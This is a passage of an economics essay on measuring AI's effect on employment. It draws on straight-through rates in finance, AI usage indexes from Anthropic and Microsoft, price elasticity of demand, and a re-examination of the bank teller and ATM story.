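With AI, a manager who used to ask an analyst for a first draft can ask the tool instead, and so can a client who used to ask a lawyer. This makes handing work to a junior harder to justify. An engineer who tells an AI tool what to draw still has to explain and check, just as with a drafter, but pays for almost no drawing time. The drafter is then worth employing mainly for reducing the engineer's checking. At the pay above, two hours of a drafter's time cost $68, so the drafter has to save the engineer at least 1.4 hours.

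There is still little good evidence on who is taking over drafting. Records of chatbot use, such as those Anthropic publishes, can show that somebody drafted a contract, but that person might have been a lawyer, a paralegal or the lawyer's client.

Work that moves to clients is the hardest to track. Bessen points out that airline kiosks moved work from ticket agents to passengers without necessarily reducing the labour involved. Passengers are not paid for this work, so job counts leave it out. Similarly, a law firm's list of licences will not include its clients' chatbot subscriptions. Professional firms could instead record the share of new jobs on which the client arrives with a draft. If that share rises while fees per job hold steady, that would suggest clients are buying the same work in a different form. If fees per job fall as well, clients are probably doing some of the work themselves.

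*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) explains how the bureau has begun to build AI into its forecasts through studies of particular occupations. In 2024 there were 22.4 architectural and civil drafters for every 100 architects and civil engineers, and the bureau's forecasts for 2034 imply 22.3. Yet the bureau itself says that BIM lets professionals do drafters' tasks and that AI makes architects more efficient. Under these forecasts, more building work will absorb the savings and the division of labour will hardly change.

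The number of architectural and civil drafters fell 6%, from 110,500 in the 2025 edition to 104,100 in the 2026 edition. Much of this one-year change may come from revised survey data, and the bureau still expects their number to grow by 5% over the next decade. If the ratio falls again in the next two editions, the forecast will look like the one for mechanical drafters in 2012.

Architects' interns deserve the same attention as drafters, although official statistics don't count them separately. They prepare construction drawings and documents, research building codes and write specifications, which licensed architects edit and seal. An architect with an AI tool might soon do these drafting tasks alone. State boards generally require about three years of such paid work before a graduate can sit the licensing exam, so a firm that stops hiring interns saves money now but has fewer people to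 promote to architect later.

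## Counting how often software finishes without a person

The engineers who took over drafting still drew the lines themselves, with a faster tool. In parts of finance, software took over the decisions, and no neighbouring occupation picked up the work. An analyst can look for this by measuring the share of cases that software completes without a person, known as the straight-through rate.

The rate does not translate directly into labour saved, because software usually gets the easy cases. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications a week, and each takes an underwriter an hour on average. If software decides 60% of them, the remaining 400 might average an hour and a half each, or 600 hours in all. The underwriters' work falls by 40%, and applications would have to grow by two-thirds to keep them all busy.

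Small changes in the share of cases that software finishes without a person matter more when that share is already high. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the cases people still handle, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. An analyst should therefore track the share left to people.

### Mortgage underwriting

An underwriter decides whether a borrower is a good enough risk to lend to. In the United States, many of the rules come from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies chartered by Congress that buy mortgages from lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter, programs that applied those rules. The lender typed in the borrower's income, debts and savings, along with details of the property. The program fetched a credit report, estimated the risk of default from data on past loans, and within minutes approved the application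 or referred it to a person.

According to the companies' federal regulator, about a tenth of the loans they purchased in 1997 had gone through such systems, and nearly six-tenths in 2002. The share that software handled without a person was lower, because it referred some of those applications to underwriters. Even when the software approved a loan, someone had to check pay slips and bank statements against what the lender had entered, and review the appraisal of the house.

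The software was also more lenient than human underwriters. In *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) tested it on Freddie Mac loans made mostly to people of modest income. Human underwriters would have accepted about half of the loans and the software close to nine in ten, yet the software predicted defaults better. Freddie Mac produced the study and had an interest in the result. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018), economists in the Federal Reserve system, agree that the systems allowed larger debts relative to income than the old guidelines usually did. Automating the decision therefore increased lending as well as reducing the work per loan.

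Official statistics do not count mortgage underwriters separately, so it is hard to say what happened to them. The "underwriters" whose numbers fell by 6% between 1988 and 2000 mostly assessed insurance risks. Loan officers, who bring in and process applications, are easier to track. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 227,000 loan officers and counsellors in 1998 and 373,000 loan officers alone in 2006. Falling interest rates explain much of that growth, since Americans took out about six times as much in mortgages in 2003 as in 1995, largely to refinance old ones. By 2010, after the housing crash, the number of loan officers had fallen to 289,400.

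People also took back some of the work after the crash. Lenders had to document borrowers' ability to repay much more carefully, and staff time per loan rose even though software still assessed the credit risk. A straight-through rate for the credit decision alone would not have shown this increase.

### Futures pits and stock exchange floors

In a futures pit, traders shouted and signalled bids to one another, and clerks recorded the deals. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange opened an electronic alternative, Globex, in 1992. Globex handled only about 15% of the exchange's volume in 2000, but it passed half in 2004, and by 2015, when the exchange's parent company closed most of its futures pits, 99% of futures trading was electronic. An analyst who looked at Globex's share in 2000 could reasonably have concluded that traders preferred the pit. Total trading would have had to grow a hundredfold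 to keep the pits as busy as before, but it grew only several-fold. Some options pits stayed open longer because complicated trades with several parts were harder to match on a screen.

The count has to cover the whole market, because work can move to a more automated competitor. In 1997 the London futures exchange still handled most trading in futures on German government bonds, and did so in a pit. A Frankfurt exchange offered the same contract on screens, and by the end of 1998 it had almost all the business. London's straight-through rate for that contract would have stayed close to zero while the work there disappeared.

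Specialists at the New York Stock Exchange each ran the market in particular shares, matching orders and trading with their own money when buyers or sellers were missing. The exchange moved most trading to automatic execution in 2006 and 2007. The Securities and Exchange Commission (2010) reported in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* that the average small order took 10.1 seconds to execute in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79% to 25% as orders went to electronic rivals. In 2008 the exchange replaced the specialists with "designated market makers", who still oversee the opening and closing auctions and step in when trading is disorderly.

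A person may still type the order for an electronic trade, but banks automated that step too. MIT Technology Review reported in 2017 that Goldman Sachs had employed 600 traders on its New York share-trading desk in 2000 and had two left, supported by 200 computer engineers. Even counting the engineers, the desk had lost about two-thirds of its people.

Other finance jobs grew. The number of securities and financial services sales agents, the official group that includes many traders, rose from about 300,000 in 1998 to more than 400,000 in 2018, mostly because more people were selling investments and advice. The number of compliance officers, who check that firms follow the rules, rose from a little over 200,000 in 2010 to more than 350,000 in 2023, though that count covers every industry and much of the growth came from new laws after the financial crisis. No official series for quantitative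 analysts, who design trading models, is long enough to compare. Few floor traders could have moved into programming or modelling without years of retraining, so growth in finance as a whole did little to help them.

### Financial analysts kept the decision

Financial analysts, who judge what companies and securities are worth, had used software heavily since the first spreadsheets. The number of analysts rose from about 170,000 in 2002 to nearly 300,000 in 2016. A spreadsheet recalculates a whole model by itself, so the straight-through rate, the share of work that software finishes without a person, is 100% for the arithmetic. The rate was close to zero for recommendations to buy or sell, because analysts still chose the assumptions and had to defend their conclusions.

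Software could take over the lending decision because lenders had records of millions of past loans, including which borrowers had defaulted. Nobody has a comparable record for judging whether a particular company is worth buying. The amount of money under professional management was also growing, which would have raised demand for analysts whatever tools they used.

AI is now moving into the work around that decision. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) cites a remark by David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, that AI can draft 95% of the prospectus for a share offering in minutes. The job used to take six people two weeks. The straight-through rate is 95% when measured in words but zero when measured in finished prospectuses, because people still write the rest and somebody has to take responsibility for the whole document.

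### Usage records as a modern substitute

Few firms publish how many cases their AI systems finish unaided. The nearest public evidence comes from AI companies' records of how people use their products. The most detailed is Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses a Claude model to sort anonymised transcripts into five types of use. Only two count as automation. In a "directive" exchange, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user also hands over a task but returns with corrections, such as asking for a more casual email.

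*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) covers both the chat product, where a person types to Claude, and the programming interface (API), through which a company's own software sends requests to the model. In August 2025, 77% of API transcripts counted as automation and 12% as augmentation, while chat was almost evenly split between the two.

| Data from | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | API: automation |
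|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | no figure |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | still dominant |
| February 2026 | 47% or less | 53% | fell sharply |

The 2025 chat figures come from Anthropic, and the 53% for February 2026 comes from the marketing news site PPC Land. Automation in chat rose eight points between January and August 2025, then fell four points by November. Anthropic concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation but that the August figure overstated its speed. A change of classifier may account for part of the movement. When Appel and colleagues ran the August conversations through the older model used for the previous edition, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%, a difference as large as the fall from August to November.

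The drop in API automation is odder, because businesses were handing over more work at the time. Anthropic notes that its programming tool, Claude Code, had grown to a large share of API traffic. Claude Code splits work into many small calls, and the index labels each call as a separate task, so a call from the middle of a long job may look like one turn in a collaboration even if no person took part. PPC Land attributes the fall to this kind of change in classification.

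By June 2026 Anthropic was comparing products by how much users left to Claude's judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and about two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the same task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. So work can become more automated as users move from chat to agents, even if the split within chat hardly changes.

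### Two answers from one index

Using the same index, Jadhav and Danve conclude that 78.7% of AI interactions are augmentation and that AI mostly enhances human work. The split is nearly reversed in API traffic, where 77% is automation. Jadhav and Danve's grouping explains much of the difference.

| Type of use | Share | Jadhav and Danve's grouping | Anthropic's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 21.3% | Automation | Automation |
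| Feedback loop | 32.5% | Augmentation | Automation |
| Learning | 29.9% | Augmentation | Augmentation |
| Task iteration and validation | 16.3% | Augmentation | Augmentation |

Counting feedback loops as automation, as Anthropic does, raises the automation share to 53.8%. Either classification is defensible, because a user who sends back three corrections has taken part in the work, but the model has done all of the writing.

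The result also depends on whether a study counts tasks or uses. Jadhav and Danve worked from interaction patterns for 3,364 tasks, whereas Anthropic's headline figures count conversations or API records. Any tally that gives each task the same weight mostly describes rare uses, because a few tasks account for most use. In August 2025 the least-used 80% of task categories made up only 12.7% of chat conversations. In November, correcting software errors accounted for 6% of conversations, though it is one entry among thousands in a list of tasks.

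Counting by task does not always make augmentation look more common. Appel and colleagues found that automation was the more common pattern for 97% of tasks in the API data, but accounted for 77% of records. In chat, it was the more common pattern for 47% of tasks, close to its share of conversations. Regrouping feedback loops probably contributed more to the 78.7% than counting by task did. The rest of the contrast with the 77% comes from comparing business software with a broader mix of use.

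Even within Anthropic's comparison of chat and API use, a chat record is a whole conversation, while an API record is one prompt and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Suppose an agent fixes a software fault in twenty calls and asks a person to approve the result. The work is 95% automated if we count calls, but its straight-through rate is zero if we count finished repairs.

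For estimating effects on employment, it is useful to weight each job by the time a person would have spent on it. Suppose an office gives an AI tool nine short translations, each of which would take a person five minutes, and one contract that takes a lawyer ten hours with the tool's help. The software finished 90% of the jobs unaided, but only 7% of the work as measured by time.

### What the user wanted and what the AI did

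In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. For each one they recorded the user's goal and the AI's action separately, rather than sorting the whole conversation into one of two groups. They then matched the goals and actions to a government list of 332 work activities. If someone asks why a spreadsheet formula fails, for instance, the user's goal is to analyse data and the AI's action is to teach.

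In 40% of conversations the two sets of activities had nothing in common. A single label for the whole conversation hides this, because a tool can mostly explain things to people whose own job is something else. The matching is also uncertain. Two human raters agreed at about 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, and the software agreed with human raters at about 0.40.

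Tomlinson and colleagues then scored each occupation, once for user goals and once for AI actions:

score = sum, over the occupation's activities, of (completion rate × scope share × importance weight)

An activity enters the sum only if it makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI finished what the user asked, and the scope share is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If an occupation has two equally important activities, and Copilot covers only one, with a completion rate of 80% and a scope share of 50%, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Financial clerks, the group that includes bookkeepers, scored 0.24 and financial specialists 0.23. These scores are best used for ranking occupations, because they depend on the 0.05% threshold and do not mean that software could do a quarter of the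 jobs.

Media and financial operations occupations leaned towards AI actions, which suggests they are more likely to delegate tasks to AI, while food preparation leaned towards user goals, which suggests assistance. Tomlinson and colleagues call it a mistake to conclude that the delegating occupations will lose jobs or pay. They point to cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers while the number of tellers grew. Even so, the bureau now uses these scores as one input to its categories of AI exposure. The data also predate the spread of AI agents.

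In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to rate whether current technology could feasibly take over a good part of the labour in 18,797 tasks across 124 countries. In every country, tasks where the technology would only replace workers outnumbered those where it would only assist them, though the model rated both as possible for roughly half of the exposed tasks. These ratings are a model's judgments of feasibility, cover older kinds of automation as well as AI, and fit the usage data only loosely. For individual tasks, the link between a country's score and its Claude use was barely detectable. An analyst can use the ratings to decide where to start measuring, but still needs to count finished cases.

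### How far to trust the count

A high rate is good evidence that software has replaced people in a task. The effect on the job depends on how much of the working week that task filled. Anthropic found that Claude covered only two of the nine listed tasks of data entry workers, but one of those tasks, reading documents and entering their data, takes up most of the workers' time. Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory research that takes up most of their time. Judged by the share of tasks alone, microbiologists would wrongly appear more affected than data entry workers.

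Software may finish a task without a person's help and still get it wrong. Anthropic estimated that the time savings it observed could raise American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. After allowing for tasks at which Claude failed, it lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for chat and 1.0 for API use. This adjustment is rough because Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded. A firm can do better by counting the cases that later go wrong, as a mortgage lender can count the loans that defaulted soon after the software approved them.

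Low rates are harder to interpret. Globex was at 15% after eight years because the system was immature and traders had not yet moved to it, not because people were better at matching orders. Some low AI rates probably reflect missing information. Appel and colleagues found that companies sent much longer inputs for complex tasks, and suspect that firms whose knowledge is scattered across files and people's heads cannot supply what the model needs. This barrier can last for years, then fall quickly once a firm organises its records.

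On the other hand, people may keep working alongside the software because they get better results that way. In February 2026, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months iterated more and delegated less than newer users, contrary to its earlier suggestion that experienced users would delegate more. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by three to four percentage points when Anthropic compared similar tasks. People who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, which would inflate the experienced group's success rate. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst can check whether the rate at which software finishes without a person jumps when a better model comes out.

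The publishers, Anthropic and Microsoft, also have an interest in the answer because they sell these tools. It is not obvious which way the bias would run, since a high augmentation share reassures workers and governments, while a high automation share appeals to employers who want to cut costs. Anthropic releases the data behind the index, which allowed Jadhav and Danve to regroup them. It has also let three outside research groups run their own studies on its usage records, but outsiders still cannot check the original conversations.

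Published data leave out much business use. The August 2025 API sample came from customers who accounted for about half of Anthropic's direct traffic, and the index does not cover rival companies' models. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers does not appear in any published record, though it may be much closer to the mortgage case than any chatbot user is.

The limited evidence from inside firms comes mostly from AI companies and their customers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions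 there came from agents waiting for a person. So even with that many machine hours, many cases still needed a person before they could finish.

Anthropic is an unusual employer, but its customers describe something similar. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around the software. A firm that reorganises this way may merge or drop the steps where a person used to check the work, so its software can finish without a person much more often even if the model hasn't improved.

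An accounting firm could produce a better figure than any of these indexes from its own files. It would take its last hundred sets of monthly accounts and count how many went to the client without anyone at the firm opening them, how many hours staff spent on the others, and how many the client sent back.

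## Estimating whether cheaper work brings more work: the bank teller case

An accounting firm that knows how many hours its software saves still cannot tell how many people it will need, because clients may buy more once the work is cheaper. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If a 2% price cut brings in 3% more orders, the elasticity is 1.5. An analyst can calculate how high the elasticity must be for an occupation to keep its jobs, then look for early evidence that it is that high.

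### The break-even rule

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works through the simplest case, a product whose price consists entirely of labour costs. If a tool cuts the labour in each unit by 1%, and competition forces firms to pass on the saving, the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, purchases rise by 1.5% and the number of jobs grows by about 0.5%. If it is 0.5, the number of jobs shrinks by about 0.5%, and if it is 1, the number stays the same.

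Pay is usually only part of the price. Suppose a consultancy sells a report for $100, of which $40 pays its analysts and the rest covers rent, data and everything else. Saving 1% of the analysts' time now lowers the price by only 0.4%. Sales still have to rise by about 1% to keep all the analysts busy, so the elasticity has to be 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. In general:

change in jobs ≈ labour saved per unit × (elasticity × labour's share of the price − 1)

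break-even elasticity ≈ 1 ÷ labour's share of the price

These approximations work for small savings. The table gives exact figures for larger ones, assuming the elasticity stays constant as savings grow.

| Labour saved per unit | Extra output needed to keep every job | Elasticity needed if pay is the whole price | Elasticity needed if pay is 40% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.0 | 2.6 |
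| 25% | 33% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 100% | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 400% | 1.0 | 4.2 |

The last column rises because the other $60 stays the same. Even if the analysts worked for nothing, the report would still cost $60, which is more than some customers would pay.

The figures also depend on customers getting the whole saving. If the consultancy keeps half of it as profit, the break-even elasticity doubles to about 5. The cost of the tool also raises it. If software saves a quarter of the analysts' time, worth $10 a report, but costs $3 a report to run, the price falls by 7% and the break-even elasticity is about 4.

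The relevant share is the occupation's pay as a fraction of what the final customer pays. For a small occupation within a large service, that share may be tiny, in which case cheaper labour will barely change the price. Bank tellers were in roughly that position, since customers pay for banking through fees and low interest on their deposits, which cover many costs besides tellers' pay.

### Cloth, steel and cars

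Bessen estimated the elasticity for three American industries, near the start of their mechanisation and again long afterwards.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Employment followed the expected pattern of growth and then decline. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed far more workers. Bessen noted in the 2016 study of computer use that machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Output had to grow fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers employed, and it grew by more than that. Employment later fell from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011 at mills making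 broad woven fabrics, and from more than 500,000 to 100,000 in basic steel.

In cloth and steel, productivity grew about as fast when jobs were increasing as when they were disappearing. Bessen concludes in *Automation and jobs* that productivity growth affects how fast employment changes, while the elasticity of demand determines whether it rises or falls. This challenges the argument that mediocre technologies are the worst for workers, because once customers have enough of the product, a much better machine makes jobs disappear faster.

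Bessen explains the falling elasticity by ranking people's uses for a product. In the early nineteenth century the average adult owned one set of clothes, so when cloth got cheaper, people bought a second set and then a third. By the mid-twentieth century most closets were full, so further price cuts added only a few sales, for uses such as curtains.

A made-up example shows how this makes jobs rise and then fall. A product has 100 possible uses, with values spread evenly between $0 and $100, and its price consists entirely of workers' pay. People buy the product for every use worth more than its price.

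| Price | Uses people pay for | Jobs (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 | 100 |
| $40 | 60 | 150 |
| $20 | 80 | 100 |
| $10 | 90 | 56 |

The first halving of the price raises employment by half, and the second cancels the gain, while the same technology improves at the same rate. An analyst who forecast employment using the elasticity measured after the first halving would have been wrong, even though the measurement was accurate. Bessen proves that such a turning point exists for several common distributions of values, as long as the price starts high enough.

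Bessen acknowledges that his estimates are rough. His model fits the history of all three industries very closely, but he fitted it to that history, and a close fit is easier to get when consumption and productivity both rise for a century. Even after he allowed for imports, employment fell below the estimates in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982, when globalisation cut jobs further. The general pattern is more reliable than any of the individual numbers. Demand has room to grow when most people cannot yet afford a product, but not when everybody already has it.

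### Cash machines and tellers

Bank tellers are the example most often used to show that automation can leave a service occupation intact. The first American cash machine opened in 1969 at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island. Customers were slow to trust the machines. *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) describes a Citibank branch in Queens in 1977 where most people preferred to queue for a teller. But a withdrawal cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter, and the United States had about 100,000 machines by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015.

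*Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives the explanation that economists and politicians have repeated since. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run the average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. (The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes Bessen with a starting figure of 21.) Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. Banks also valued tellers more for what ATMs could not do, such as getting to know small-business owners and selling them loans. Total teller employment grew by 6.2% between 1988 and 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

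Multiplying the two changes gives a different answer:

13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93

The figures in the story imply that the number of tellers fell by 7%, or by 11% if the average branch started with 21 tellers instead of 20. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54% to make up for the drop from 20 tellers per branch to 13, so something else must account for the growth in teller jobs.

The most likely explanation is that the figures count all branch employees, not just tellers. They match those in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008), a study for the Federal Reserve that is almost certainly their source. The study included managers and loan officers in its count, and found about 20 employees per branch in 1988 and a little over 13 in 2004. If banks moved loan processing and other office work out of their branches during those years, tellers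 per branch fell by less than a third. For teller jobs to grow by 6% while branches grew by 43%, tellers per branch would have had to fall by about a quarter.

The 43% figure, which covers 1988 to 2006, also needs correcting because it counts only commercial bank branches. Over the same years, savings associations, which also take deposits and employ tellers, lost many of their branches, often because commercial banks bought them. Each branch bought this way raised the commercial count without creating teller jobs. The combined number of urban branches rose by 13%. Neither count includes credit unions, which also employ tellers.

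In the corrected account, cash machines took over much of the cash handling, the number of branches grew modestly, and tellers per branch probably fell by much less than people usually say.

### Did cheaper branches bring more branches?

The modest growth in branches may have had little to do with cash machines. Until the 1980s and 1990s, many states limited how many branches a bank could open, and where. The economist Timothy Taylor, on his blog The Conversable Economist, adds the relaxation of these rules to Bessen's explanation. According to the Cato Institute's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, deregulation ended with the Riegle-Neal Act, which let banks open branches across the country from June 1997. In Illinois, where the rules had been strict, the number of banking offices grew by about 66% between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27% for commercial banks nationally.

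Hannan and Hanweck could estimate the effect of deregulation because states changed their rules in different years. They followed more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004 and compared each market before and after deregulation, controlling for nationwide changes each year. Full freedom to branch within a state was associated with about 10% more branches in urban markets and 5% more in rural ones. That effect is too small to explain the 43% rise in commercial branches, but it is large relative to the 13% rise in all urban branches.

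Customers also became more numerous and richer. In the same study, a 10% larger population in an urban market was associated with 7% more branches, and 10% higher income per person with 6% more. Between 1988 and 2005, the American population grew by 21% and total real disposable income by nearly 66%. Combined with these national figures, the estimates imply that population and income growth alone would have increased the number of urban branches by about 38%, three times the actual increase.

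Something must therefore have been holding down the number of branches. The failure of many savings associations was one cause. Cash machines themselves may have been another, since customers who can withdraw money at a supermarket have less need for a nearby branch. Hannan and Hanweck found that branch numbers grew faster in markets where staff per branch fell faster, as Bessen's account predicts. But they do not claim that one caused the other, and they suggest as an alternative that newer branches were simply smaller.

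The popular account treats the rise in branches as customers' response to a lower price. Estimating an elasticity from it would require knowing how much cheaper a branch became, how much of that saving reached customers, and how many branches would have opened anyway. None of the published figures gives the first two, and the third could exceed the total growth in branches. The teller case is good evidence that an occupation can survive the automation of its main task, but weak evidence that cheaper work created the demand that saved it.

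### The branches close

The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010, according to Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*. By 2023 about 20,000 had gone. Closures outnumbered openings in every year from 2010, with more than 4,000 closures in 2020.

Teller numbers fell too, but published counts disagree about how far.

| Count | Around 2010 | Latest figure | Change |
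|---|---|---|---|
| All teller jobs | about 485,000 | about 340,000 | −30% |
| Full-time tellers | 332,000 | 164,000 (2022) | −51% |

The first row comes from Kiernan's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, which reports that more than 340,000 teller jobs remain, nearly 30% fewer than in 2010. The starting figure is calculated from those two numbers. The second row comes from Oks and appears to be the household-survey series that FRED publishes as *Employed full time*, which excludes part-time workers.

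The second count is lower because it leaves out part-time workers, but that doesn't explain why it fell faster. Banks may have cut full-time posts first, and may also have renamed some. Kiernan describes "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers" who now do part of the old job, and people with those titles would probably not tell an interviewer they were tellers. The full-time series is also erratic. It rose from 308,000 to 342,000 between 2006 and 2007, an 11% increase that no account of the industry explains.

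The choice of base year matters as much as the choice of series. Oks's essay opens with a claim by the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, that the country has more tellers today than when the cash machine was created. Oks calls this wrong, and it clearly is if measured from 1980, when the bureau counted 506,000 tellers. But the bureau counted only 225,000 in 1970, a year after the first machine. Definitions have changed since then, so the comparison is loose. Vance's claim may be literally true of the number of jobs, but it is still misleading about what happened to tellers after 2010.

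The decline will probably continue. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of teller jobs to fall by 44,700, or 13%, between 2025 and 2035. eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* gives the 2025 total as 339,200.

### Oks's argument, and the other suspects

Oks argues that the cash machine did only part of the teller's job, so tellers still had other work as long as customers came to the branch, whereas mobile banking removed the reason to come. Once customers could pay, deposit cheques and check balances on a phone, fewer of them visited, and demand for the tellers' remaining work fell without anyone having to automate it. In line with this, Schickling (2026) reports in *Vanguard Chief Economist* that the share of bank customers who called the branch their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025.

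This shows a limit of the break-even rule. Bessen's model works only if the product has no close substitute, or if the substitute's price stays about the same. After 2010, a bank could have halved the cost of a branch visit without bringing back customers who could do the same errand at home for free.

The financial crisis could also explain the decline in tellers, since it peaked in 2008, a year after Apple introduced the iPhone. Oks argues against this on the grounds that there were about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007, and that the decline continued as banks recovered. But the 2010 count does not rule out the crisis as a cause, because banks take years to close branches after a crisis while they wait for leases to expire and integrate the banks they have merged with.

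Keil and Ongena, in *The demise of branch banking*, tested the explanations against each other with 26 years of data from 3,143 counties. Branch closures were associated with technology, but also strongly with weak banks and industry consolidation. Oks's essay does not deal with consolidation. A merged bank that owns two branches on the same street will usually shut one. Adams and Sherlund, in *Where's the Branch?*, found evidence of such overlap. The number of branches fell by 19% between 2014 and 2024, but the average distance to the nearest one rose by between 0.02 and 0.28 miles, depending on population density.

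But banks had been merging for decades while the number of branches grew, so mergers alone cannot explain why the number began to fall. The pattern of closures also points to customers' habits. Narayanan and colleagues found that banks recently closed about 5% of branches a year in places where depositors move their money quickly for a better interest rate, and fewer than 2% where depositors stay put. Depositors who move their money tend to be younger, better educated and early to adopt mobile banking. The gap was small before the crisis and has widened since, whereas the effects of the crisis should have faded.

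Most likely, mobile banking kept the decline going, while weak banks and mergers affected when it started and which branches closed first. "The iPhone" is also shorthand for several changes. Customers had been able to bank online since the 1990s, and Schickling points out that a 2000 law gave electronic signatures the same force as ink, which banks needed to open accounts or make loans entirely remotely.

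An analyst could have seen trouble before the number of tellers fell. The Financial Brand reports figures from FMSI, which counts visitors and transactions in its client banks' branches. Tellers handled about 20 transactions an hour in 2003 and barely 15 in 2013. Over two decades, the labour cost of each transaction more than doubled, because pay rose while tellers served fewer people. FMSI sells software for managing branch staff and benefits if banks believe they are overstaffed, but its figures suggest that banks were keeping branches open for reasons other than the volume of work in them. A single change of habit could start a decline in such a job, even while headcount is steady.

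### Measuring the response early

Published elasticities are rarely available for the specific service an analyst is studying, such as monthly bookkeeping for small firms, but four kinds of evidence can be used instead.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses AI to cut its monthly fee by 15%, from $400 to $340, and its number of clients grows by 15% over the next year. If similar firms that kept their fees the same grew by 5% that year, the price cut brought in only about 10% more clients, so the elasticity is about 0.7 rather than 1. If pay makes up 40% of the fee, the firm would need an elasticity of at least 2.5 to keep all its staff.

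Even 0.7 is probably too high for the whole profession, since some of the new clients will have left a competitor. To estimate the effect on the number of jobs in the occupation, the firm can ask new clients who did their books before and count only those who answer "nobody".

It also helps to check whether prices fell. If firms save a third of their hours but the usual fee has not changed for two years, they are keeping the saving, and customers have had no price cut to respond to. Demand may still respond when competition forces fees down, so flat volume at a flat price is weak evidence about elasticity.

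**Waiting lists** show that people already want more than the profession can supply at the current price, so a tool that saves time can raise output without a price cut. The risk is counting the backlog as yearly demand. If a clinic sees 1,000 patients a year and has 300 waiting, clearing the list adds 30% to one year's work. Work in later years grows only if the clinic also sees new patients who would previously have given up or never asked.

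**Unserved customers** are the equivalent of Bessen's nineteenth-century adult with one set of clothes. It is useful to know what share of possible customers buy nothing, and why. If 40% of small landlords have never used a lawyer to draft a lease, and most of those say it costs too much, a large price cut could open a new market. But if most say a standard form from the internet is good enough, cheaper lawyers will not attract them.

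Elasticity tends to be high where most possible buyers cannot afford the product. Electronic search of legal documents may be an example. Bessen notes that the number of paralegals grew even though electronic search took over work they did.

**Pilot regions** give the cleanest evidence, and Hannan and Hanweck's study of state rules is a model for them. A firm that plans to offer cheaper AI-assisted work everywhere can start in randomly chosen cities and compare changes in volume there with changes elsewhere. The choice needs to be random because a manager will naturally pick cities where demand is already growing. The trial also has to last long enough for people to change their habits, since a two-month trial of cash machines in Queens in 1977 would have wrongly suggested that nobody wanted them.

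These estimates will go out of date. Bessen expected elasticities to change slowly over ten or twenty years, but warned that rapid cost cuts from AI could saturate markets sooner. A forecaster should repeat the measurement after each large fall in price.

### Jobs with few tasks

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas thinks analysts should look at two things, demand and the number of tasks in a job. He builds on a 2026 debate in which viral rankings of AI exposure had persuaded many people that exposed jobs were doomed.

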